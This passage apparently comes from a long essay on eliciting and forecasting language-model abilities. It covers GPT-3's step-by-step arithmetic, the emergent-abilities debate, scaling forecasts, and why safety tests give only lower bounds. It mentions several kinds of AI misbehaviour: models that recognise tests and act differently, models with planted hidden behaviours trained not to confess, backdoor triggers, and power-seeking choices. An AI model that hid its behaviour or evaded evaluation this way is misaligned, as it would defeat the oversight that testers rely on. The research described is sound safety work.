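That decline is much steeper than the toy model predicts. If each operation in a longer equation were as reliable as a single one, the language model would get 0.83², or 69 per cent, of the two-operation equations right and 0.83³, or 57 per cent, of the three-operation ones. Doing several operations at once therefore seems to make each of them less reliable. A model that wrote them out one at a time might score closer to 69 and 57 per cent. The comparison is rough, because longer equations may also contain harder numbers.

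A model can reach a correct answer through faulty steps, so Wei and colleagues read 50 of the model's correct solutions to GSM8K problems. The logic and mathematics were sound in 49 of them. The researchers left open whether a network that produces such text is really "reasoning".

### Did the GPT-3 of 2020 already have the ability?

Wei and colleagues used text-davinci-002 in the final version of their paper, and Kojima and colleagues used it in their main experiments. This was not the model that players used in July 2020. It belonged to OpenAI's InstructGPT series, a later set of GPT-3 models that the company had trained to follow instructions. The 2022 results therefore don't measure what GPT-3 could do all along, though people often describe them that way.

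According to Kojima and colleagues, text-davinci-002 was trained on data from as late as June 2021, nearly a year after kleptid's tweets. It could have learned from text by people who already knew the trick. Kojima and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation gives no sign that the company designed InstructGPT for multi-step reasoning, but they acknowledge that the public knew little about the training data. A high score from this model therefore cannot show that an earlier one had a hidden ability.

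Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3, which OpenAI still offered under the name "davinci" in the spring of 2022. Their appendix lists the percentage of MultiArith problems that it and two later versions solved.

| Prompt | Original GPT-3 (davinci) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 8.1 | 14.0 | 33.7 |
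| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
| Eight examples with steps | 44.3 | 36.8 | 93.0 |

With eight examples in the prompt, written steps raised the original model's score on MultiArith from 8.1 to 44.3 per cent. This gain of 36 points was about three-fifths of the 59-point gain for text-davinci-002. With no examples, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the original model's score by 16 points, only about a quarter of the 61-point gain for text-davinci-002. MultiArith contains 600 problems, so the margin of error on a score of 44.3 per cent is about four points either way, and chance cannot explain a 36-point gain.

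Wei and colleagues had reached a similar result in January 2022. The main results in the first version of their paper came from the 137-billion-parameter model, which Google had trained only to predict text, rather than from text-davinci-002. Its score on MultiArith rose from 7.6 to 45.0 per cent, almost exactly as davinci's did in the tests by Kojima and colleagues. Wei and colleagues then repeated several tests on davinci, the original GPT-3, and described its results on arithmetic as comparable. Two groups therefore found much the same gain in davinci, and the Google model's results show that a model can benefit from written steps without being trained to follow instructions.

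The original model, davinci, had much less of the ability on harder problems. If its GSM8K score was also close to the Google model's, it solved roughly 15 per cent of the problems with steps, compared with 46.9 per cent for text-davinci-002. On a task that involved joining the last letters of two names, davinci scored 28.4 per cent with steps, while a later GPT-3 model scored 55.8 per cent. Using text-davinci-002's figures to illustrate what OpenAI missed in 2020 therefore exaggerates the ability by a factor of two or three.

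Even the lower figures are somewhat uncertain. The researchers could reach davinci only through OpenAI's service, so they could not check that its parameters were the same as in 2020. They also tested it on word problems, not on the two-digit multiplication in OpenAI's paper. Still, the results agree with the players' accounts, and together they make it very likely that GPT-3 could already solve some problems step by step when OpenAI released it.

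We can't tell from the scores alone what OpenAI's later training added. It may have made an existing ability more reliable, taught the models better arithmetic, or both. It certainly made the ability easier to find. A user of text-davinci-002 needed only one sentence to get most of the benefit, while the original model scored 19.0 per cent with that sentence and more than twice as much with worked examples. This fits the records from 2020, in which players wrote whole scenes to get GPT-3 to work through a problem.

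## 2022–2023: the dispute over whether new abilities can be predicted

Chain-of-thought prompting helped large models a great deal but didn't help most small ones, so a researcher who had tried it only on small models would have dismissed it. In 2022 researchers began to argue about how general this problem was, and whether developers could use small models to predict what the next, larger model would be able to do.

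### A smooth average

Developers can forecast a model's average error at predicting text. This error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 10 per cent has a loss of 2.30, and one that gives each 20 per cent has a loss of 1.61.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that, with enough data, the loss falls along a simple curve as the number of parameters N grows:

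L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for 1.5 billion parameters, roughly the size of the largest model they trained, and 1.60 for 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. The constants depend on the training text and on how the software splits it into tokens, so the GPT-3 figure is only an illustration of how far beyond its existing models a developer can try to predict.

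In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that this regularity leads developers to overestimate what they know. A company can calculate in advance what a lower loss will cost, which makes large models a safer investment, but it can't calculate what the model will do. They compared the loss to the average weather of a season, which is easier to forecast than the weather on a given day. Any single task makes up a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change a great deal while the average loss barely changes.

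Their clearest example came from OpenAI's tests of GPT-3. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, a model with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent. The formula above predicts that the loss falls by only 18 per cent between the last two sizes, while the score rises tenfold.

Another of their examples is weaker. Gopher, a model from the AI company DeepMind, scored 60 per cent on a broad multiple-choice test called MMLU at its full size of 280 billion parameters. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But the full model is nearly fifty times as large as those versions, and a steady rise in scores over that range would produce the same two figures.

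### Abilities that appear with scale

Jason Wei, who had led Google's work on chain-of-thought prompting, gathered dozens of such cases with another group that summer. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In practice, they looked for tasks on which models scored about as well as random guessing up to some size and clearly better above it.

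"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) plotted performance on eight tasks across five families of models. On a set of arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

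OpenAI's researchers got only chance results from GPT-3 on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. They suspected that GPT-3's design was the cause and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which shares the basic design, later beat chance when Google scaled it from 62 to 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues took this as evidence that scale alone can produce an ability that experts thought might require a different design. But GPT-3 itself had beaten chance with Brockman's prompt in 2020, so the ability may already have been there at 175 billion parameters. Describing an ability as "not present in smaller models" can therefore only mean that nobody had found it with the prompts they tried.

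The size at which an ability appears also depends on how the developer trained the model. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better training data may be the reason, though nobody has tested each difference between the models separately. A developer therefore can't assume that a model lacks an ability just because it is smaller than the first model that showed it.

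### All-or-nothing marking

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed that many of the jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose increasingly large models attempt sums with ten-digit answers and get a mark only if the whole answer is right. The probabilities multiply, as in Gwern's toy model, so if each digit is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

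| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |

The first two columns change steadily. The last stays near zero through the first three rows and then rises sharply, from about 11 to about 60 per cent as accuracy on each digit goes from 80 to 95 per cent. Someone who saw only that column would think the larger models had suddenly learned to add. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors aren't independent, but the curves they calculated by assuming they are looked much like the published ones.

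They tested the idea on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact answers counted as correct, the models appeared to gain these abilities suddenly. The researchers then scored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each one. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

A short test can also make a weak ability look absent. When the researchers generated more test problems, every model in the family did better than chance, even when only exact answers counted as correct.

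Multiple-choice tests have a similar threshold. On a question with two options, a model fails if it gives the right one a probability of 49 per cent and passes if it gives it 51 per cent. The Brier score, which here is the squared distance between that probability and 1, barely changes, from 0.26 to 0.24. Several of LaMDA's jumps on BIG-Bench disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to this score. This is a good answer to Wei and colleagues, who had considered the scoring objection in 2022 and called it "at best an incomplete explanation" because jumps also occurred on tasks that didn't require long answers.

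More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed on BIG-Bench appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple choice. That figure would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those scores anyway, so the re-marked outputs are better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues also created "emergent" abilities on purpose. They took image classifiers that improved steadily with size and gave credit only when a model labelled every image in a group correctly, which made the scores jump.

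Their paper won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but public accounts of it made broader claims than the paper did. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his colleagues wrote that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and they warned readers not to conclude that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They had no access to PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, so they couldn't rescore the outputs behind several of the best-known cases.

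### The replies

Wei answered in May 2023 in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that some jumps become smooth when performance is scored differently, but argued that people often care about the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 doesn't help, even if it earns partial credit. Exact correctness also matters for many dangerous abilities. A program that is 95 per cent correct may not run, and a model's developer needs to know when the model will be able to write one that does.

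This reply shows that the jump matters, but not that it is unpredictable. If accuracy on each digit rises steadily, a developer can extrapolate it to calculate when whole answers will start to be correct. Wei agreed that such a forecast would be very significant, but thought nobody had yet shown that it worked for exact-match or multiple-choice scores.

He also pointed to cases that the scoring explanation doesn't fit. On a task of transcribing text from the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself bends sharply at a certain model size. On some other tasks, scores get worse as models grow and then recover. All-or-nothing marking can make steady improvement look sudden, but it can't make it look like a decline. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task on which larger models had done progressively worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

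In 2024, Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reported related points from other researchers. Tianshi Li, of Northeastern University, objected that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which scores would jump, or when. Alex Tamkin, of Anthropic, said the literature still showed jumps even when scoring was continuous, and on tasks with only one step.

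A real jump in ability is also plausible. One hypothesis, which Schaeffer and colleagues call very interesting, is that language consists of many separate small skills and that larger models learn more of them. A model may fail a task that needs five such skills until it has learned all five. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities may appear abruptly for a reason like this, while others only seem to.

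That conclusion is probably right, but the matter is still open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The dispute did establish that a jump in a score is poor evidence of a jump in the model's abilities unless someone has also checked a score that gives partial credit.

### Forecasts for tasks with a test

OpenAI had already used a smooth score to forecast a specific ability. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The predictions were extrapolated from smaller models and used the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem, instead of a count of problems solved. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* calls the predictions very accurate for the group of problems it presents. According to Wei, OpenAI could predict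 some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, but other abilities had proved unpredictable even from models trained with half the computing power.

For its HumanEval forecast, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and published the result for the third easiest group. The method also requires every model in the comparison to solve each problem at least once, given enough attempts, because nobody can extrapolate from a pass rate too low to measure. It therefore cannot forecast abilities that small models never show, which are the ones a safety team would most like to forecast.

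In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and a different group of researchers identified another reason that scores on multiple-choice tests have proved hard to forecast. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30 per cent answers correctly if the most probable wrong option has 25 per cent, but incorrectly if that option has 40 per cent. A forecaster must therefore predict how the probability of each wrong option will change, as well as that of the right one.

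Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved the forecasts without removing these limits. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews the field and reports that accuracy on a task often follows a simple curve when researchers control how they train the models. A developer can then extrapolate from computing power to accuracy with some confidence. But the curves often fail in realistic settings, where models differ in their data and training methods and the scores are noisy. Some researchers therefore first identify the predictable tasks and forecast only those.

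As models grow, their performance levels off on some tasks and gets worse on others, so no single formula fits every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead describes a neural network trained on the records of openly available models. The network uses a model's accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens to predict its later accuracy. Across 66 tasks, the forecasts were off by 1.99 per cent on average, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard formula. The network also worked on tasks and kinds of model that were not in its training data.

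This is progress for developers who want to know how a training run will turn out. But a low average error can hide a large error on a single task, which is the case that matters for safety. Forecasts that missed by 1.56 on 65 tasks and by 30 on the last would have the same average error. The forecasts also rest more on observed patterns than on theory. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that nobody has a clear explanation of why the loss follows a power law, so it is hard to predict where the curve might bend.

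### Abilities that nobody has named

Each of these forecasts requires a chosen task and a way to score it. Estimating how often a finished model will do something rare, from a sample of its answers, is a separate problem, but it also requires a named behaviour. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that developers may not know most of what a trained model can do, because it accepts any input on any subject. Wei also wrote that nobody knows the full range of abilities that have emerged, because nobody has tested all possible tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues did not dispute this, since their argument concerns a fixed task and a fixed set of outputs.

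Ganguli and colleagues illustrated the point with a task they believe nobody should give to a language model: predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. They used records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS, a risk-scoring program, had already assessed. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, close to COMPAS's 66 per cent. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

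The models' accuracy at this task rose smoothly with their size, so a developer who had measured it in small models might well have predicted the ability in larger ones. But a developer has no reason to test a general writing assistant on criminal sentencing, and without such a test the developer would not see the trend.

GPT-3's step-by-step arithmetic shows the same limit on a task that OpenAI had already tested in 2020. The task, two-digit multiplication, is one of the two that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. Partial credit for each digit could have helped OpenAI forecast how well a larger model would multiply when it had to answer at once, but nobody would have learned from those scores to let the model write out its working first.

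## 2023: the argument that no test can rule out a surprise

Bowman's claim of April 2023 goes beyond the dispute over forecasts because it concerns a finished model that its developer can test at will. Bowman called developers' record of recognising a new model's abilities before release "spotty" but did not set out a proof. The reasoning behind the claim is short, and most of the disagreement is about its implications.

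### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Take a model and a task, and let s(e) be the model's performance when someone uses the elicitation method e. A method here means a complete set-up: a prompt, a scaffold, a budget and perhaps some cheap further training. If E is the set of all methods that anyone might use, the model's capability at the task is its best performance over the whole set:

C = max s(e), for all e in E.

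A tester tries a much smaller set of methods, T, all of which are also in E. The best test result is therefore a lower bound on C, and it can be much lower than C. To get an upper bound, the tester has to assume something about the untried methods, for instance that none of them would do much better than the best one in T.

Such an assumption can look reasonable, as it did in OpenAI's test of two-digit multiplication. Extra examples had almost stopped raising GPT-3's score, but E also contained a conversation in which a character explains each step, and the scores gave no sign of it.

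Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reach the same conclusion in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance, and cite a case in which a new scaffold multiplied the score of an unchanged model. They also point out that a model can learn from its prompt. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task may look safe, yet could succeed if a user supplies the right text.

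One weakness in the definition of C is that someone has to decide how much further training counts as cheap. A developer can teach a model almost anything with enough training, so an upper bound that covered any amount of it would be useless. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers have no agreed, rigorous definition of a capability, which they need before they can formally claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

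### The trouble with the sample

There seem to be too many possible prompts for any test to rule out a surprise. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different prompts of 20 tokens. A machine that had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

But a huge number of possible inputs does not by itself make testing inadequate, because a tester can rely on understanding the mechanism or on a representative sample. A pocket calculator can add about 10²⁰ different pairs of ten-digit numbers, and we trust it without checking them all because we know how it works. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is about as accurate in a country of 300 million people as in one of 3 million.

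Neither is available for a language model. Bowman wrote that, as of early 2023, no technique could satisfactorily show what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model uses to produce an answer. He also warned that several methods that at first seemed insightful had later proved severely misleading.

Sampling fails for a different reason, which is that the tester needs a sample of the prompts people will write after release, and those don't exist yet. A random draw from the 10⁹⁴ strings would be almost entirely gibberish. Users also respond to what the model does and tell each other which prompts work. A sample of GPT-3's traffic from June 2020 would probably have contained few scenes of a character explaining his arithmetic, but by late July players were writing them on purpose.

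Tests miss behaviour for at least five reasons:

- The behaviour is too rare to turn up in a test of ordinary size.
- Nobody has written a test for it.
- Someone finds a better way to elicit it after release, as the players did.
- The conditions of use change, for example when a company connects the model to new tools.
- The model recognises the test and behaves differently.

More testing helps with rare behaviour, but it doesn't help with behaviour that no test covers.

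### Rare behaviour

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no failure. If the model fails at rate p, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the developer can exclude only rates higher than that. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, the model would fail 300,000 times in 100 million uses.

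| Tests without a failure | Highest rate not excluded | Failures at that rate in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

To be confident of no more than about one failure, the developer would need three times as many tests as there will be uses. The figures in the last column are upper limits, and a model that passes 1,000 tests may never fail. They hold only if the tests are a random sample of what users will ask.

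Srivastava (2026) uses the same arithmetic in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* to calculate how many queries a tester needs to observe a rare failure. If a model misbehaves on one query in 1,000, the tester needs 2,996 queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once, and 4,606 for a 99 per cent chance.

An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the behaviour in question. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time in an ordinary test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. A tester who can measure such small chances can use them to forecast what will happen when people send many more queries.

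Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from those. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. For many kinds of data, the theory predicts a straight line at the top end:

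ln(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

As an invented example, suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top query in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. On a line of this kind, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The next two exponents are therefore about −2.7 and −1.8, so the top query in 10,000 would get the dangerous answer about once in 460 attempts, and the top query in 100,000 about once in 60. The developer would have good reason to worry even though all 1,000 test queries had looked harmless.

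The main experiments concerned instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers treated 100, 500 or 1,000 queries as the test and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one sentence containing the instructions, rather than the probability of any useful answer.

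The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Some misses must have been large, because the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. This is an important advantage, because underestimates give the developer false confidence.

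In a smaller and more realistic trial, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 100 to 500 times per query, and checked them for a keyword. They correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half its attempts. They also applied the method to 100,000 sets of instructions that told a model to act in a role such as medical or sales assistant, and forecast how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking option in a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no set of instructions in the test had made the power-seeking option the more likely choice.

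This helps a developer who fears a particular rare failure. However, the largest simulated release had 500,000 queries, while widely used models answer billions a day. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the release queries from the same source, and they acknowledge that real attackers adapt.

The method also requires someone to name the behaviour in advance, because calculating the probability of an answer depends on having a rule for recognising it. Naming the task is not enough. A forecast from OpenAI's plain multiplication questions would have revealed nothing about a scene with a mathematics teacher, because none of the questions included one.

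### Behaviour that nobody thought to test

Researchers have tried to find unexpected behaviour by having another model generate the tests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), Lu, Hu and Clune use one model as a "scientist" and another as its "subject". The scientist receives a selection of earlier tasks, proposes a new one and writes a program to mark it. It discards the task if it is too similar to an existing one. The subject attempts the task several times, and the system records consistent successes as capabilities and consistent failures as weaknesses.

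With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. The model solved a variant of a famous logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed at three simple arithmetic operations in a row. Human reviewers judged 92 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic marking, though it was slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks.

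About 20 per cent of the scientist's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so Lu and colleagues conclude that they had not fully uncovered GPT-4o's abilities. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it produced 2,873 new tasks, including kinds that GPT-4o had not proposed. The collection therefore depends on which model writes the tasks.

The results of an automated search also depend on how the subject attempts the tasks. Lu and colleagues had the subject use chain-of-thought prompting because, by 2025, it was well known to bring out more ability. A similar system in May 2020 could have proposed two-digit multiplication, had the subject answer immediately, and recorded multiplication as a weakness. An automated search can easily include known elicitation methods, but the next surprise may depend on one not yet discovered. The experiments also covered only single exchanges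 of text, not long conversations or work with tools.

Other methods look for differences between models, on the theory that a developer who knows an older model well needs to examine only what has changed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which two models receive the same prompts and a third describes how their answers differ. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that groups AI agents' actions by similarity and highlights those that are unusually common in one model or benchmark for a person to judge. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) covers changes caused by post-training. Its method uses a random sample of real user prompts and groups the changes by the training examples they resemble.

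Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare the models' internal activity instead. They train a program called a crosscoder to break that activity down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and reserve some features for each model alone. Without telling the program what to look for, they found a feature in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for claims of American superiority. When they strengthened or suppressed the Qwen feature, the model's answers on sensitive topics changed as expected.

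Unlike a fixed benchmark, all these methods can find behaviour that nobody has named. But they all assume that the behaviour differs between the models or groups being compared, and that it leaves some trace on the text the researchers use. They would miss an ability that both models have, and they would also miss one that appears only with an unusual prompt, unless the sample includes such a prompt.

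It is hard to say how much such searches miss, because nobody has a complete list of what a real model does. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Bowman, avoided this problem by planting the behaviours themselves. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained each version not to confess. An automated investigator, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

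The investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another model write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. Tools for inspecting the target model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that used only its output, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

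The investigator was a small model with a limited budget, so a stronger one might do better. On the other hand, it was told there was a behaviour to find and was allowed ten guesses. The planted behaviours were also mostly propensities rather than abilities. Still, the best tool missed the behaviour in two runs out of five.

### What mathematicians have proved

Some researchers have tried to prove that the gap can't be closed. Their theorems are useful mainly for showing which assumptions a proof needs.

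Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved part. A prompt full of text that the bad part would be likely to write acts as evidence that this part is speaking. If each sentence favours the bad part by an average of at least β on a logarithmic scale, then after n sentences the odds in its favour are roughly

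α / (1 − α) × e^(βn).

With α at one in a million and β at 1, the odds pass 50-50 after about 14 sentences. Reducing α to one in a billion raises the number only to about 21. Wolf and colleagues therefore conclude that if training makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompt will still bring it back. The proof requires the two parts to remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes. It also concerns what a model tends to do, not what it knows, so a prompt can make a model behave like a malicious chemist without giving it any knowledge of chemistry.

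*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. The theorem implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour meets a given standard. If such a verifier existed, someone could write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "safe" and behaves well if it is "unsafe", so that either verdict would be wrong.

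The theorem depends on the words "every possible program". A particular language model with a limit on its input and output is a much easier case, because it always finishes. Melo and colleagues point out that one could in principle check such a network on every input, which takes 2ᴸ checks for inputs of L bits. For prompts of 20 tokens, that is again 10⁹⁴ checks, which is infeasible but not logically impossible. A clever method might also avoid checking the inputs one by one.

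*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds an argument, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that any consistent formal system rich enough to describe a fully general AI cannot prove some true statements about that AI's safety. The argument doesn't show that the statement a developer cares about is one of them. Such proofs limit universal methods but leave open whether someone can verify one model for one purpose.

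Srivastava's result is closer to the practical problem. He considers a model that misbehaves only on certain trigger inputs, which are rare in testing but common in use, and gives the example of a self-driving car whose owner lives in a snowy region although its makers seldom tested it in snow. Let ε be the share of triggers in the tests, δ their share in use, L the extra harm on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, and m the number of tests. Then no method of estimating the harm can guarantee an average error below

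(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose an unsafe car always fails in snow, and snow occurs in one test in 10,000 but in half of all journeys. After 1,000 tests, there is a 90 per cent chance that none took place in snow, in which case the unsafe car has the same record as a safe one. The formula gives a minimum error of about 11 percentage points, while the two cars' true failure rates differ by 50 points.

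The formula covers a tester who draws cases at random, but one who chooses them deliberately would think to include snow. Srivastava's bound for deliberate testers is much weaker, because in that construction the triggers are on average as rare in use as in testing. He gets a strong result against clever testers only by assuming that the model contains a cryptographic lock and that someone outside holds the key. That is a serious possibility if a saboteur has tampered with the model, but it describes GPT-3 poorly, because that model's hidden ability appeared when it was simply asked to show its working.

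### Objections

Nobody tests a bridge or an aircraft under all conditions either, but engineers seldom rely on tests alone. They can work out from a theory of structures that a beam that has held ten tonnes will also hold seven, so one test covers a range of loads. No comparable theory connects a language model's answer to one prompt with its answer to another, and a small change of wording can turn a failure into a success. The argument therefore counts against inferring safety from failed attempts alone, and it doesn't condemn ordinary engineering practice.

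Given their theorem, Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts with proven properties, or using a separate program to check each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless reply. Such a filter guarantees that every output passes the check, whatever the model can do. But it is hard to write a check that recognises every harmful output, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

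Another objection, which is correct, is that "cannot rule out" is a much weaker claim than "likely". The argument applies as much to a tiny model as to the largest, though few people worry about the tiny one. A developer can't use the argument to work out how probable a surprise is, and has to get that estimate from another source.

A thorough search that finds nothing should lower the estimate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and uses a search that would find such an ability 58 per cent of the time, like the best tool in AuditBench. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

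(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5 per cent.

A search that works 90 per cent of the time would bring it down to 1.1 per cent. Planted behaviours are valuable because they let a developer measure how often a search succeeds instead of guessing. The measurement is only a guide, since a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident.

Past experience offers limited reassurance. If ten earlier models had shown no dangerous surprises, that record would still be compatible with a rate of up to 26 per cent per release, by the same calculation as for the 1,000 tests. Earlier models are also not a representative sample of new ones, because new models can usually do more.

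A developer can also get an upper bound by stating the missing assumption and defending it. This is common in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barnett and Thiergart distrust any such argument that rests only on a model's failure to show an ability. But they accept that tests could in principle establish the risk of misuse, if the testers are better than any attacker at getting dangerous abilities out of the model.

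In terms of the earlier formula, let A be the set of methods available to attackers. If the testers' set T contains everything in A, then

max s(e) over A ≤ max s(e) over T.

The developer then doesn't need to know C, the best performance any method could produce, because the test result gives an upper limit on what attackers can achieve.

This answers well the claim that failed tests can never support a conclusion about risk, but the condition is hard to meet. Testers can gain an advantage by using a version of the model without safety training, or by training the model further for the dangerous task. They lose much of that advantage if someone steals the model's parameters or the developer publishes them. They may outdo amateurs but still fall behind a government with secret expertise. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current tests miss important threats or fail to reveal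 a model's full abilities.

The bound also covers only the harms that testers have considered. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained partly on genetic data might identify biological threats that people have missed, and a tester would have no reason to look for those. The bound does not cover a model that pursues harmful aims of its own either, since such a model might use abilities that no human had elicited. Even for misuse, the bound assumes that attackers know no better method than the testers. Attackers can keep trying after the tests have ended, so this assumption has to hold for as long as the model is in use. In GPT-3's case, it would have held for about five weeks.

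## 2023–2026: how much more a finished model can do

A test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, so developers want to know how far below the real ability the result is likely to be. Better elicitation would change few release decisions if it added only a few points, but it might change more if it added as much as a new generation of models does. At the end of 2023, researchers began to estimate this elicitation gap, first from other people's published results and then from their own experiments.

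### Gains measured in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared "post-training enhancements", which are ways to improve a model after training, such as better prompts, search tools and repeated attempts.

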